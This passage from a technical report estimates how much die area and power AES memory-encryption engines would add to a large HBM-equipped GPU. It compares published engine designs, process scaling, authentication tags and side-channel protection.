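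The speeds are consistent with the engine's design and clock. It has hardware for two rounds, so the ten rounds of a 128-bit key take five cycles per block. A 256-bit key takes seven cycles. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for protecting server memory against tampering, gives the engine's clock as 2.1 GHz. At that clock, the engine processes 53.8 Gb/s with a 128-bit key and 38.4 Gb/s with a 256-bit key.

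Even in a 45 nm process, Intel's engineers fitted at least one full AES round into a cycle at 2.1 GHz. This is good evidence that AES can run at the 1.95 GHz the reference GPU needs.

The published areas differ. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues give 0.15 mm², as do Banerjee and colleagues in a table of earlier engines, while Mathew and colleagues give 0.052 mm² for the layout of the two rounds. The larger figure probably covers the whole accelerator, including the circuits that generate round keys, hold data and control the engine, and it is the safer figure for a standalone engine. But a pipelined memory engine with stored round keys needs mostly round hardware, so 0.052 mm² per two rounds may be closer. Five copies of the two rounds would make a ten-stage pipeline of 0.26 mm² in 45 nm, while five copies of the full accelerator would take 0.75 mm².

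Both figures include hardware for decryption, which counter mode doesn't use. Mathew and colleagues give the area of one S-box as 759 square micrometres. If each round has 16 of them, the S-boxes take up 47% of the two-round layout. S-boxes also account for a large part of Banerjee and colleagues' engine in their power and area breakdown, so a smaller S-box is the most obvious way to shrink the circuit.

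Voltage strongly affects both energy per bit and speed. Intel's accelerator reached 66 Gb/s at 1.35 volts. At 0.32 volts, it used only about 0.5 pJ per bit but slowed to 0.8 Gb/s, so a GPU would need 66 times as many engines as at 1.1 volts. Efficiency records for AES engines are therefore of limited use here unless the speed is also reported.

Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues adapted the figures to AES engines they wanted to put on memory chips, where the clock is 500 MHz. One engine handles 12.6 Gb/s at that clock, but the smaller of their two DDR4 chips transfers 12.8 Gb/s, so they used two engines to cover a shortfall of less than 2%. Their total of 70.8 mW matches the power of two Intel engines, at 125 mW each, scaled in proportion to the clock and to the square of the voltage, which rises from 1.1 to 1.2 volts. This method keeps the energy per bit constant when only the clock changes, which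 is reasonable as long as leakage is small.

### Low-power engines and newer processes

Papers on secure accelerators often use much smaller engines for their estimates. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022), a design for an AI accelerator with encrypted memory, quotes a 28 nm engine of 0.0031 mm² that encrypts 0.991 Gb/s and draws 3.85 mW, or 3.9 pJ per bit. Encrypting 8 TB/s would take about 64,600 of these engines. Per unit of bandwidth, they would take slightly more area than Intel's 45 nm accelerators, although 28 nm transistors are much smaller.

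Banerjee and colleagues' table of earlier work includes three more engines of this kind. Intel's 22 nm serial engine has 1,900 gates and uses 30.1 pJ per bit at 0.9 volts. Zhang and colleagues' 40 nm serial engine has 2,300 gates and uses 8.9 pJ per bit at the same voltage. A 130 nm design by Hämäläinen and colleagues, which was synthesised but not fabricated, has 3,200 gates, takes 160 cycles per block and uses 37.5 pJ per bit.

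Intel's 22 nm engine uses 13 times as much energy per bit as its 45 nm engine, even though the 22 nm process is two generations newer and the engine runs at a lower voltage. In this comparison, the engine's structure matters more than the process.

Serial engines can be efficient when they run slowly at a low voltage. Zhang and colleagues' engine uses 2.2 pJ per bit at 0.47 volts, a quarter of what it uses at 0.9 volts. *A Compact 1,257-Gbps/W Byte-Serial AES Accelerator* (2023) describes a 22 nm engine that uses 0.8 pJ per bit. But a GPU would need too many serial engines for them to be practical.

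Intel 4 is the process closest to the reference GPU's. *A 7-Gbps SCA-Resistant Multiplicative-Masked AES Engine in Intel 4 CMOS* (Kumar, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of an engine fabricated in that process, which supports 128-bit and 256-bit keys. The engine is much slower than Intel's 45 nm accelerator because it was designed to resist side-channel attacks, in which someone works out the key by measuring a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions.

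Kumar and colleagues protected their engine with masking, which mixes random values into the calculation so that these measurements reveal less about the key. The masked engine was 65% larger and 4% slower than an unprotected one, and recovering its key took at least 34,000 times as long. They note that more conventional masking adds over 100% to the area because of the S-boxes.

Encrypted HBM may need side-channel protection, because an attacker who can open a GPU package to probe its memory wires can probably measure the chip's emissions too. Xuan and colleagues exclude such attacks, so their gate counts don't include protection. A 65% increase for protection would bring their pipelined engine to about 130,000 gates. But hundreds of engines working on different blocks inside a 1,000 W chip would produce a noisy signal, which might make the attack much harder than on a single engine. A designer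 would need measurements from a GPU to know how much masking is worthwhile.

### Longer keys and authentication tags

The gate counts so far are for 128-bit keys, but NVIDIA uses 256-bit keys in its existing encryption. A pipeline for 256-bit keys needs 14 stages, which scales the 78,800 gates to about 110,000 and the energy from 1.3 to 1.8 pJ per bit. A round-parallel engine would take 15 cycles per block, so it would take 15 engines to match the pipeline's throughput, with a total of about 138,000 gates before any extra storage for the longer key.

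If the GPU uses AES-GCM, each engine also needs a multiplier to compute authentication tags. Banerjee and colleagues describe one built from a chain of identical stages, each handling one bit of a 128-bit block. They chose a chain of four stages, which takes 32 cycles per block, because it had the lowest product of area and energy. Their complete AES-GCM engine has 29,900 gates. The AES part can finish a block in 11 cycles, so it waits for the multiplier about two thirds of the time.

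A GPU engine must accept a block every cycle, so its multiplier needs all 128 stages. Lee and colleagues put a single-cycle multiplier at 60,100 gates and 57.7 pJ per block, which brings the pipelined engine to 138,900 gates and 1.7 pJ per bit. Tags thus add 76% to the engine's area and 35% to its energy, not counting any extra AES runs. With a 256-bit key as well, the total is about 170,000 gates and 2.3 pJ per bit, more than twice the area of the plain 128-bit engine.

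### The engines in common units

The next table compares the engines on a common scale. All figures are for 128-bit keys, although this is an assumption for GuardNN's engine. The area per GB/s is based on reported throughput for Intel's 45 nm accelerator and GuardNN's engine, and on an assumed 1 GHz clock for the rest. Doubling that clock would halve their area per GB/s.

| Engine | Process | Basis | Speed | Area | Area per GB/s | pJ per bit |
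|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined, Xuan and colleagues | Probably 65 nm | Synthesised | 1 cycle per block | 78,800 gates | 4,900 gates | 1.3 |
| Round-parallel, Xuan and colleagues | Probably 65 nm | Synthesised | 11 cycles | 9,200 gates | 6,300 gates | 1.5 |
| Serial, Xuan and colleagues | Probably 65 nm | Synthesised | 336 cycles | 3,000 gates | 63,000 gates | 6.0 |
| Round-parallel, Banerjee and colleagues | 65 nm | Fabricated | 11 cycles | 10,600 gates (0.015 mm²) | 7,300 gates (0.010 mm²) | 4.1 at 0.8 V |
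| Two-round, Mathew and colleagues | 45 nm | Fabricated | 53 Gb/s at 2.1 GHz | 0.15 mm² | 0.023 mm² | 2.4 at 1.1 V |
| Serial, Zhang and colleagues | 40 nm | Fabricated | 336 cycles | 2,300 gates (0.0043 mm²) | 48,000 gates (0.090 mm²) | 8.9 at 0.9 V |
| Low-power, GuardNN | 28 nm | Quoted | 0.991 Gb/s | 0.0031 mm² | 0.025 mm² | 3.9 |
| Serial, Intel | 22 nm | Fabricated | 336 cycles | 1,900 gates (0.0022 mm²) | 40,000 gates (0.046 mm²) | 30.1 at 0.9 V |
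| Serial, Hämäläinen and colleagues | 130 nm | Synthesised | 160 cycles | 3,200 gates | 32,000 gates | 37.5 at 1.2 V |

The pipelined engine has the lowest gate count per GB/s and the lowest energy per bit in the table, but its figures are among the least tested because they come from synthesis for a much slower application. Researchers have fabricated fully pipelined engines, so the structure can be built.

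The 65 nm chip appears to need less than half as many square millimetres per GB/s as Intel's 45 nm accelerator, despite its older process. This is partly because the comparison assumes a 1 GHz clock. The 65 nm chip's published results are at 16 MHz, and there is no evidence that it could run at 1 GHz. Intel's accelerator also supports decryption and longer keys, and its designers built it for speed.

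Converting Intel's area into gates gives a rough idea of how much area a fast clock adds, but the conversion is uncertain because it depends on the assumed gate density. Banerjee and colleagues' chip has about 707,000 gates per mm² at 65 nm. Ideal scaling raises that to 1.47 million at 45 nm, at which density Intel's two rounds would have the area of 77,000 gates. Zhang and colleagues' 40 nm engine is much less dense, at 535,000 gates per mm², and scaling from it gives 22,000 gates for the same two rounds.

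Two stages of the synthesised pipeline have about 16,000 gates, so Intel's rounds are between 1.4 and 5 times as large. Part of the difference is decryption hardware that a counter-mode engine could leave out. The rest probably comes from running at 2 GHz in a 45 nm process, and faster transistors would reduce it. For a GPU engine with 128-bit keys and no tags, 78,800 gates is therefore best treated as a low estimate, and five times that, about 390,000, as a cautious upper estimate.

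## Die area for a full set of engines

At the low estimate of 78,800 gates each, the 256 engines have 20.2 million gates in total. A two-input gate has four transistors, so the engines have about 81 million transistors, or 0.04% of the reference GPU's 208 billion. The GPU averages 130 million transistors per mm² over its 1,600 mm². At that density, the engines would take up 0.6 mm².

This estimate is close to the smallest believable one. Estimates scaled from the area of engines in older processes are 2 to 25 times as large. Part of the difference comes from assumptions about how much a circuit shrinks between an older process and a 4 nm one, but most of it comes from differences between the engines themselves.

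### Scaling old designs to a 4 nm-class process

Process names such as "45 nm" no longer correspond to any one dimension on the chip, so the ratio of the names is a poor guide to area. Transistor density is better. Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, sets out the usual formula, a weighted average over a small logic gate and a large storage cell:

$$D = 0.6\,\frac{T_{\text{NAND}}}{A_{\text{NAND}}} + 0.4\,\frac{T_{\text{flip-flop}}}{A_{\text{flip-flop}}}$$

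Here $T$ is the number of transistors in a cell and $A$ is its area. The formula excludes SRAM (on-chip memory), so it suits AES engines, which are almost entirely logic and registers.

WikiChip lists 138.2 million transistors per mm² for TSMC's N5 process, which belongs to the same family as the reference GPU's 4NP process. The higher figures often given for N5 are probably wrong. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* gets 177 million by multiplying the density of TSMC's 7 nm process by the 1.84-fold improvement the company advertised. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* traces the often-repeated 171 million to the same kind of multiplication. Real chips fall well short of both figures. According to SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²*, Apple's first N5 chip reached only 78% of the density then expected, which is 97% of the density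 WikiChip lists.

The starting density for 45 nm takes a short calculation. AnandTech's *Intel’s 10nm Cannon Lake Silicon Design* gives 37.5 million transistors per mm² for Intel's 14 nm process. Sarangi and Baas (2021), in *DeepScaleTool*, report that a circuit at 14 nm took 0.37 times the area it had taken one generation earlier, and that the normal ratio is 0.49. Going back three generations gives

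$$37.5 \times 0.37 \times 0.49 \times 0.49 \approx 3.3$$

million transistors per mm² at 45 nm. A 45 nm circuit should therefore shrink by a factor of about 41.5 in N5. The target process matters less than one might expect. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology* estimates 123.4 million transistors per mm² for Intel 4, which would make the factor 37.

Sarangi and Baas built their tool for this kind of conversion, but its result is hard to accept here. It divides a circuit's area by 8.3 from 130 nm to 45 nm and by 755 from 130 nm to 7 nm, which implies a factor of 91 from 45 nm to 7 nm. A density of 3.3 million transistors per mm² at 45 nm would then become 300 million at 7 nm, more than twice the density of N5. The method they compare it with gives 110 instead of 755, which implies a factor of 13 from 45 nm and a density of 44 million, barely better than Intel's 14 nm process.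 Sarangi and Baas report an area error of only 1.7% for the step from 10 nm to 7 nm, but small errors compound over the eight generations from 130 nm to 7 nm.

*Tessera* (2026), a design for encrypting model weights on edge devices, uses a gate area of 0.4 square micrometres at 28 nm. That is 2.5 million gates, or 10 million transistors, per mm², so N5 is 13.8 times as dense. The 28 nm figure is plausible because it falls between the densities that the generational ratios above give for 32 nm (6.8 million transistors per mm²) and 22 nm (13.9 million).

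| Conversion to N5 | Factor used | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| From 45 nm | 41.5 | 37 with Intel 4's density, 53 with the 177 million figure for N5, 91 and 13 from the two scaling methods |
| From 28 nm | 13.8 | 12 with Intel 4's density, 18 with the 177 million figure |
| From a gate count | 34.5 million gates per mm² | 31 million with Intel 4's density |

### What the engines would occupy

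Encrypting 64,000 Gb/s takes 1,208 of Intel's 45 nm accelerators, which run at 53 Gb/s each. At 0.15 mm² each, they would fill 181 mm² at 45 nm and 4.4 mm² in N5. Mathew and colleagues give an area of 0.052 mm² for the two rounds alone, which would reduce the totals to 63 mm² and 1.5 mm².

The low-power 28 nm engine quoted in *GuardNN* gives a much larger area. The 64,600 engines needed for 8 TB/s would fill 200 mm² at 28 nm and 14.5 mm² in N5. *GuardNN* puts the added area at 0.3%, but that figure is for 344 engines on Google's first TPU. Those engines supply about 43 GB/s, and the reference GPU has nearly 190 times that bandwidth.

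| Starting point | Area in original process | Area in N5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pipelined engine, 78,800 gates | – | 0.6 mm² |
| Intel's two rounds | 63 mm² at 45 nm | 1.5 mm² |
| Intel's whole accelerator | 181 mm² at 45 nm | 4.4 mm² |
| *GuardNN*'s low-power engine | 200 mm² at 28 nm | 14.5 mm² |

The 25-fold gap between the top and bottom rows comes from the choice of engine and has little to do with scaling. At 875 MHz, the low-power engine takes about 113 cycles per block, and its area corresponds to roughly 7,750 gates. Accepting one block per cycle would therefore take 113 of these engines, or 876,000 gates, 11 times as many as one pipelined engine. The low-power engine's slower clock accounts for the remaining factor of 2.2. A GPU designer could avoid needing the 14.5 mm² by using pipelined engines.

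Intel's accelerator is more informative because its clock of 2.1 GHz is about what the GPU needs. Its two rounds take 2.6 times the area of the equivalent pipeline stages because of the fast clock, the decryption hardware and real wiring. Including the rest of the accelerator multiplies the area by another 2.9. A memory engine needs some of this extra circuitry, but 1,208 separate copies of it would be wasteful.

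*Tessera* provides a check on the lowest figure. It puts a pipelined engine for 256-bit keys at about 100,000 gates, or 0.04 mm² at 28 nm, close to the 110,000 gates obtained by adding four stages to the 78,800-gate engine. If these engines ran at the GPU's clock, 256 of them would occupy 10 mm² at 28 nm and 0.7 mm² in N5. This support is limited because *Tessera* projects the area from published synthesis benchmarks and again leaves out the wiring.

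At the other extreme, *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) assumes that one AES engine usually occupies over 1 mm² and provides about 8 GB/s. The thousand engines needed for 8 TB/s would then cover more than 1,000 mm², nearly two thirds of the reference GPU. This assumption is far too pessimistic for a modern chip, because Intel's accelerator provides 6.6 GB/s from 0.15 mm² even at 45 nm.

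### Evidence from a 7 nm design

The biggest remaining doubt is how many gates an engine needs to run at 2 GHz in a recent process. The best evidence is from Nannipieri, Di Matteo and colleagues. *VLSI design of Advanced-Features AES CryptoProcessor* reports their synthesis of an AES processor for a European server chip in TSMC's 7 nm process, at 2.55 GHz. Its throughput is 32.64 Gb/s with a 128-bit key and 23.31 Gb/s with a 256-bit key. These rates equal 10 and 14 cycles per block, so the core does one round per cycle.

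The core has 21,730 gates, more than twice as many as the 9,200-gate engine with the same structure. Some of the difference comes from supporting both key lengths and decryption, and the rest is probably due to the clock speed.

Fourteen copies of this core would make a pipelined engine for 256-bit keys with about 304,000 gates. An actual engine should need fewer, because every copy would include decryption hardware and the means to switch between rounds. The real figure should lie between 110,000 and 304,000 gates, with a midpoint of about 200,000. For a 128-bit key, ten copies would have 217,000 gates, so the cautious upper estimate of 390,000 derived from Intel's 45 nm layout looks too high.

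In the 7 nm design, the core makes up only 17% of the complete processor, which has 131,450 gates. Hardware for nine encryption modes adds 36,490, and key registers, control logic and interfaces add 73,230. Much of that serves features a memory engine could do without, such as six key slots with separate access rights and the ability to interrupt one job for a more urgent one. Adding all this hardware to each of the 256 engines would take only 28 million gates, or 0.8 mm². That is large compared with the area of cores that have hardware for one round, but much less so compared with that of 14-stage pipelines.

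### What has to be added to a bare engine

A 256-bit key expands to 15 round keys, totaling 1,920 bits. At five or six gates per bit, storing them takes about 10,000 gates per engine. Engines on the same memory controller could share one copy, but this would require running up to 1,920 wires to each engine.

Authentication tags require a multiplier, which needs about 60,000 gates to keep up with a pipelined engine. They also increase the number of engines the GPU needs from 256 to 288 with one tag per 128 bytes, or to as many as 384 with one tag per 32 bytes.

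Pads that are ready before the data arrives are held in buffers. *Tessera* provides a 4 KB buffer for a memory slightly slower than one of the GPU's pseudo-channels, and 256 buffers of that size hold 1 MB. WikiChip gives 0.021 µm² for N5's smallest SRAM cell, so 1 MB of cells takes up 0.18 mm². In small memories, the circuits around the cells also take up a lot of area, so 0.5 mm² is a more realistic total.

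The circuitry that manufacturers use to find faulty parts after production adds about 10% to the area, which is a reasonable guess. Wiring adds more. An area calculated from synthesis gate counts leaves no space between cells, but a real layout needs gaps for the wires. AES needs many crossing wires because it shuffles bytes across the full width of the block in every round. The estimates below assume that cells fill 60% to 80% of the space.

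*Protection against physical attacks.* Masking adds 65% to an engine's area in the version by Kumar and colleagues and over 100% in conventional versions. Masking doesn't necessarily stop fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the circuit with a laser or a voltage glitch and deduces the key from the corrupted results. *A 100-Gbps Fault-Injection Attack-Resistant AES-256 Engine* (2023) reports that a laser attack on an unprotected engine needed 6.6 million encryptions to find the key. An engine at 2 GHz does that many in 3.3 milliseconds, although an attacker would still have to aim a laser at the right spot inside a running GPU. The protected version lost no speed. *A 4.7-to-5.3Gbps Fault-Injection Attack Resistant AES-256 Engine* (2024) reports 12% more area for a much slower engine, also in Intel 4. The percentage could differ for a pipeline.

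### Low, central and high totals

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates in the 14 rounds | 110,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Round keys, gates per engine | Shared | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tag multiplier, gates per engine | None | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Protection against physical attacks | None | None | 112% |
| Number of engines | 256 | 288 | 384 |
| Test logic | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Space filled by cells | 80% | 70% | 60% |
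| Pad buffers | 0.2 mm² | 0.5 mm² | 1 mm² |
| **Total area** | **1.3 mm²** | **4 mm²** | **17 mm²** |
| **Share of both dies** | **0.08%** | **0.25%** | **1.1%** |

In the central case, 288 engines of 270,000 gates each have 78 million gates, or 86 million with test logic. They would cover 2.5 mm² with no gaps between cells, or 3.5 mm² with cells filling 70% of the area. Buffers bring the total to 4 mm².

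Intel's accelerators give a rough check on the central estimate. They are slower with a 256-bit key, so the GPU would need 1,685 of them. Their scaled area would total 2.1 mm² for the rounds alone, or 6.1 mm² for the whole accelerators. The central estimate falls between these figures, although it includes tags and buffers and they don't.

The central estimate of 4 mm² would drop to 3 mm² without tags, or rise to 5.7 mm² with Kumar and colleagues' masking added to the AES hardware. Even the high estimate is about 1% of the GPU's area. It combines pessimistic choices that are unlikely to occur together: a tag on every 32 bytes, conventional masking on everything including the multipliers, and a loose layout.

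The totals exclude caches for security metadata and engines for the link between the two processor dies. Encrypting that link would take 625 engines, or roughly another 9 mm² at the central estimate of area per engine, which is more than the engines for memory need. Rubin, with 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, would need about 2.4 times the reference GPU's engine area before any saving from a newer manufacturing process.

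### Space at the edge of the die

The engines take up a quarter of one percent of the whole chip's area, but they have to go near the memory interfaces, where space is much harder to find than in the middle of the die.

Patel and colleagues explain that HBM can occupy only two edges of the processor, because the other two carry the connections that leave the package. The physical interface (PHY), the circuitry that drives the wires to the memory, has to sit at the edge, with the memory controllers close behind it. Each of the reference GPU's two dies is already about as large as a lithography machine can print, so the designers can't enlarge a die to fit the engines and would have to take the area from something else. For scale, 4 mm² of N5's smallest SRAM cells would store about 24 MB, though a real cache of that area would hold considerably less.

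In August 2026 NVIDIA announced NVHBM, a custom base die for HBM stacks that contains the memory controller, which normally sits on the processor. NVIDIA says that moving the controller and using a new PHY reduce the PHY and its supporting area by up to 67% compared with standard HBM4E, an upcoming version of HBM. It gives the resulting gain in compute area as up to 25% in a table and up to 30% in the text. Amazon's chip-design subsidiary Annapurna Labs is the first customer, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack*.

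These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much area an HBM interface takes. Let $I$ be the area of the interface and $C$ the compute area. If all the extra compute area comes from the smaller interface, then

$$0.67\,I = 0.25\,C \quad\Rightarrow\quad I \approx 0.37\,C$$

The interface would then occupy 27% of the two areas combined, or 31% if the compute gain is 30%. Both estimates are probably too high, because they rely on "up to" figures from a product announcement and because some of the gain may come from space on the package. NVIDIA also says that the compute die expands into the space freed by a narrower interface.

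Applying these shares to 1,600 mm² gives a memory interface of 430 to 500 mm². HBM4 has twice as many data wires per stack as the B200's HBM3E, so half that area, about 220 to 250 mm², is a better guess for the B200. The central estimate of 4 mm² for the engines is a bit under 2% of this, and the high estimate is about 7%. Encryption would therefore enlarge the memory interface noticeably only if the GPU needs heavy protection against physical attacks.

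If the memory interfaces line four die edges of about 25 mm each, two on each die, engines with a total area of 4 mm² would form a strip 40 micrometres deep along all four edges. At the high estimate, the strip would be 170 micrometres deep. A strip that thin is unlikely to force a redesign, but every wire between the caches and the memory would have to cross it.

Counter mode can relieve some of this congestion, because only the XOR has to be on the data path. The AES pipelines can sit further inside the die and send their pads to the edge. Each pseudo-channel then needs 128 extra wires for its pads, or about 33,000 across the GPU. Direct encryption doesn't allow this, because the data itself has to go through the engine.

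The AES engines would have to stay on the processor side of the interface even if the memory controller moved into the HBM stack, as it does in NVHBM. If the engines moved too, data would cross the wires between the two chips unencrypted, and an attacker probing the package could read it. The engines would take up the same area, but a larger fraction of the interface, which NVIDIA is trying to shrink by two thirds.

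## Power drawn by the engines

In the central case, the engines occupy 0.25% of the silicon but draw about 37 W, or 3.7% of the reference GPU's 1,000 W limit. The estimate falls to 6 W under less cautious assumptions and rises to about 100 W under more cautious ones, mostly because it is uncertain how much energy a 4 nm-class process saves.

Power is energy per bit times bits per second:

$$P = E \times B$$

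The engines' power is the data rate times the energy per bit, so at 64 Tb/s each picojoule per bit adds 64 W. Twice as many engines at half the clock use about the same power, as long as the voltage stays the same and leakage is small.

### Published engines before scaling

The pipelined engine in the comparison by Xuan and colleagues uses 165 pJ per block, or 1.29 pJ per bit, so encrypting 8 TB/s would take 83 W. Mathew and colleagues measured Intel's 45 nm accelerator at 125 mW, and enough copies of it to encrypt 8 TB/s would draw 151 W with a 128-bit key. The accelerator is slower with a 256-bit key, so the total would rise to 210 W if each copy still drew 125 mW.

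The low-power 28 nm engine quoted in *GuardNN* uses 3.9 pJ per bit, or 249 W at 8 TB/s. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2019) described this engine in *A 923 Gbps/W, 113-Cycle, 2-Sbox Energy-efficient AES Accelerator in 28nm CMOS*, and the efficiency in that title is equivalent to only 1.1 pJ per bit. The 1.1 pJ figure is probably for a lower voltage, at which the engine would run more slowly.

| Engine | Process | pJ per bit | Power at 8 TB/s |
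|---|---|---|---|
| *Tessera*'s assumption, 256-bit key | 28 nm | 0.5 | 32 W |
| Shan and colleagues, best efficiency | 28 nm | 1.1 | 69 W |
| Pipelined, Xuan and colleagues | Probably 65 nm | 1.3 | 83 W |
| Round-parallel, Xuan and colleagues | Probably 65 nm | 1.5 | 97 W |
| Intel's accelerator, 128-bit key | 45 nm | 2.4 | 151 W |
| Intel's accelerator, 256-bit key | 45 nm | 3.3 | 210 W |
| *GuardNN*'s engine at 875 MHz | 28 nm | 3.9 | 249 W |
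| Serial, Xuan and colleagues | Probably 65 nm | 6.0 | 384 W |

*Tessera* gives a power of 90 mW for its engine at 179 Gb/s, but cites no source for the 0.5 pJ per bit that figure is based on. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* gives a much higher figure, hundreds or thousands of milliwatts for an engine that handles about 8 GB/s. Even Intel's accelerator, from 2011, is near the bottom of that range. Reaching 8 TB/s would take a thousand such 8 GB/s engines, which would draw at least 100 W and possibly more than the whole GPU.

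Lowering the voltage saves power but takes too much area. At 0.32 volts, Intel's accelerator encrypts 2.2 Tb/s per watt, so encrypting the full 8 TB/s would take only 29 W, even at 45 nm. But each accelerator runs so slowly at that voltage that the GPU would need 80,000 of them, which would cover about 290 mm² even in N5.

### Scaling to a 4 nm-class process

Most of a fast circuit's energy goes into charging and discharging its gates and wires:

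$$E_{\text{switch}} \propto C V^2$$

Here $C$ is capacitance, the charge a gate or wire needs for each volt of change, and $V$ is the supply voltage. The estimates below assume 0.75 volts, the voltage at which Nannipieri and colleagues synthesised their 7 nm design. The part of the saving that comes from voltage is therefore known, but how much the capacitance falls is less certain.

The low estimate assumes that capacitance shrinks in proportion to a circuit's width, which is the square root of its area. Going from 65 nm to N5 would then reduce capacitance by a factor of 7, and the drop from 1.2 to 0.75 volts would cut energy by another factor of 2.6. With a 256-bit key, the synthesised pipeline's energy would fall from 1.8 to 0.10 pJ per bit, or 6 W for the GPU. The same method gives about 0.54 pJ per bit for this engine at 28 nm and 0.9 volts, so *Tessera*'s unsourced 0.5 is at least plausible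 as a projection from synthesis results.

This rule probably overestimates the energy savings from recent processes. Between the 65 nm round-parallel engine and the 7 nm core with the same structure, energy fell by a factor of 7.7, less than half the factor of 18 assumed for the move to N5. The 7 nm core's extra functions account for some of the gap.

The high estimate assumes that capacitance doesn't fall at all and only the lower voltage saves energy. With a 256-bit key, Intel's accelerator would then go from 3.3 to 1.5 pJ per bit, or 98 W at 8 TB/s. Smaller transistors and shorter wires must save some energy too, so this is a cautious figure for an engine without tags or protection against physical attacks.

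*Central.* The 7 nm core needs the least conversion. It draws 6.46 mW and encrypts 23.31 Gb/s with a 256-bit key, which is 0.28 pJ per bit. Three adjustments turn this into an estimate for the GPU:

| Step | pJ per bit |
|---|---|
| 7 nm core with a 256-bit key | 0.28 |
| One tag per 128 bytes: 37.5% more | 0.38 |
| Move from 7 nm to the 4 nm class: 25% less, assumed | 0.29 |
| Real switching activity, wiring and control logic: doubled, assumed | 0.57 |

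The doubling is a guess, but the synthesised figure may be too low. The core draws 0.297 mW per thousand gates, and the hardware for the nine encryption modes draws 0.299 mW. The core's figure should be much higher, because the core works in every cycle while only one mode runs at a time. The near-identical figures suggest that the synthesis software applied a standard level of switching everywhere instead of simulating real encryption. In a working AES engine, about half the bits between rounds change in every cycle, and the S-boxes can switch several times before they settle.

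Excluding the energy added for tags, the central case assumes about an eighth of the energy per bit of Intel's 45 nm accelerator. Lower voltage alone would cut the accelerator's energy to a little under half, and ideal capacitance scaling as well would cut it to a fourteenth. An eighth seems reasonable because it lies between the two.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Synthesised pipeline | 7 nm core | Intel's 45 nm accelerator |
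| Energy per bit | 0.10 pJ | 0.57 pJ | 1.5 pJ |
| Power at 8 TB/s | 6 W | 37 W | 98 W |
| Share of 1,000 W | 0.6% | 3.7% | 10% |

A power measurement from a fast, unmasked engine in a 4 nm-class process would narrow this range more than any further work on scaling. *A 100-Gbps Fault-Injection Attack-Resistant AES-256 Engine* describes such an engine in Intel 4, and 640 of them would cover the GPU's memory bandwidth.

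At the central estimate of energy per bit, the engines would draw 100 W at Rubin's original bandwidth of 22 TB/s and 88 W at the 19.2 TB/s that NVIDIA now lists. Assuming Rubin has a power limit of 2,000 W, these are 5% and 4.4% of the limit. A newer manufacturing process would lower both figures.

### Why GuardNN's 1.8% doesn't carry over

*GuardNN* estimates that memory encryption adds 1.8% to the power of Google's first TPU and 0.3% to its area. The TPU is a 28 nm AI chip of 331 mm² that draws 75 W and has 272 Gb/s of memory bandwidth. The estimate is for 344 engines of 0.0031 mm² and 3.85 mW each, a total of 1.07 mm² and 1.3 W.

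At their full clock of 875 MHz, 275 engines would be enough. The count of 344 makes sense if the engines run at the TPU's own 700 MHz, but then each should draw only about 3.1 mW, and the overhead would be 1.4% of the TPU's power instead of 1.8%.

Both percentages are small because the TPU has little memory bandwidth for its power, 3.6 Gb/s per watt. The reference GPU has 64 Gb/s per watt, about 18 times as much. With the same 28 nm engines, the TPU's 1.4% becomes 25% for the GPU, which is the 249 W in the first table.

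Bandwidth per square millimetre has risen even more, by a factor of 49, yet the same engines would take up only 0.9% of the GPU's area in N5. Shrinking a circuit reduces its area in proportion to the square of its dimensions, while its capacitance falls at best in proportion to the dimensions themselves. A newer process can therefore offset much of the effect of higher bandwidth on area, but much less of its effect on power. Even under the generous scaling rule, *GuardNN*'s engines would draw about 47 W on the reference GPU if their original voltage was 0.9 volts.

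Using fewer, faster engines could change the power overhead on this GPU, although *GuardNN* suggests that the overhead would probably be similar. The pipelined engine uses a third of the energy per bit of *GuardNN*'s low-power engine, even though it probably comes from an older process.

### Comparison with the energy of HBM

Moving data to and from HBM takes much more energy than encrypting it. In slides for a January 2026 panel at Stanford, Ralph Wittig of AMD Research puts HBM at about 3.5 pJ per bit, which comes to about 224 W at 8 TB/s. The central estimate for the AES engines, 0.57 pJ per bit, is 16% of HBM's energy per bit, and the low and high estimates are 3% and 44%.

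Wittig's slides don't define exactly which parts of a memory access the 3.5 pJ includes. If that figure leaves out some of the energy used inside the memory dies, the engines' share is lower.

*Tessera* calls its engine's power negligible, which is fair for DDR5. It assumes DDR5 uses 15 pJ per bit, so encryption at 0.5 pJ per bit adds about 3%. The same engine would add 14% to HBM's energy per bit.

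If the processor and memory were stacked directly, encrypting data would take more power than transferring it. Wittig gives a transfer energy of about 0.2 pJ per bit for this arrangement. In the same slides, Sudeep Bhoja of the chip company d-Matrix reports 0.35 pJ per bit from a test chip with an N5 logic die stacked on a memory die. At 0.35 pJ per bit, transferring 8 TB/s would take 22 W, compared with 37 W for encrypting it. A stack like this might have less need for encryption, because an attacker would have to reach connections between two bonded dies.

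Encryption could also slightly raise the power HBM itself draws. Ciphertext looks random, so on average half the wires change state from one transfer to the next. The wires change state less often when carrying plaintext with long runs of zeros. The effect is probably small for model weights, whose low-order bits already look close to random.

### Memory traffic and idle engines

The engines draw 37 W when the GPU moves 8 TB/s continuously. If inference reaches 82% of peak bandwidth, they draw 30 W. When the GPU is busy with calculations and uses only a quarter of its memory bandwidth, they draw about 9 W.

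These savings depend on clock gating, which stops the clock signal to idle circuits. Without it, the pipeline's registers keep using power even when no blocks arrive. A controller can gate a pipeline one stage at a time, so only stages holding a block receive a clock signal. Leakage continues unless the chip also disconnects the power supply, which would be impractical for engines that have to respond within nanoseconds.

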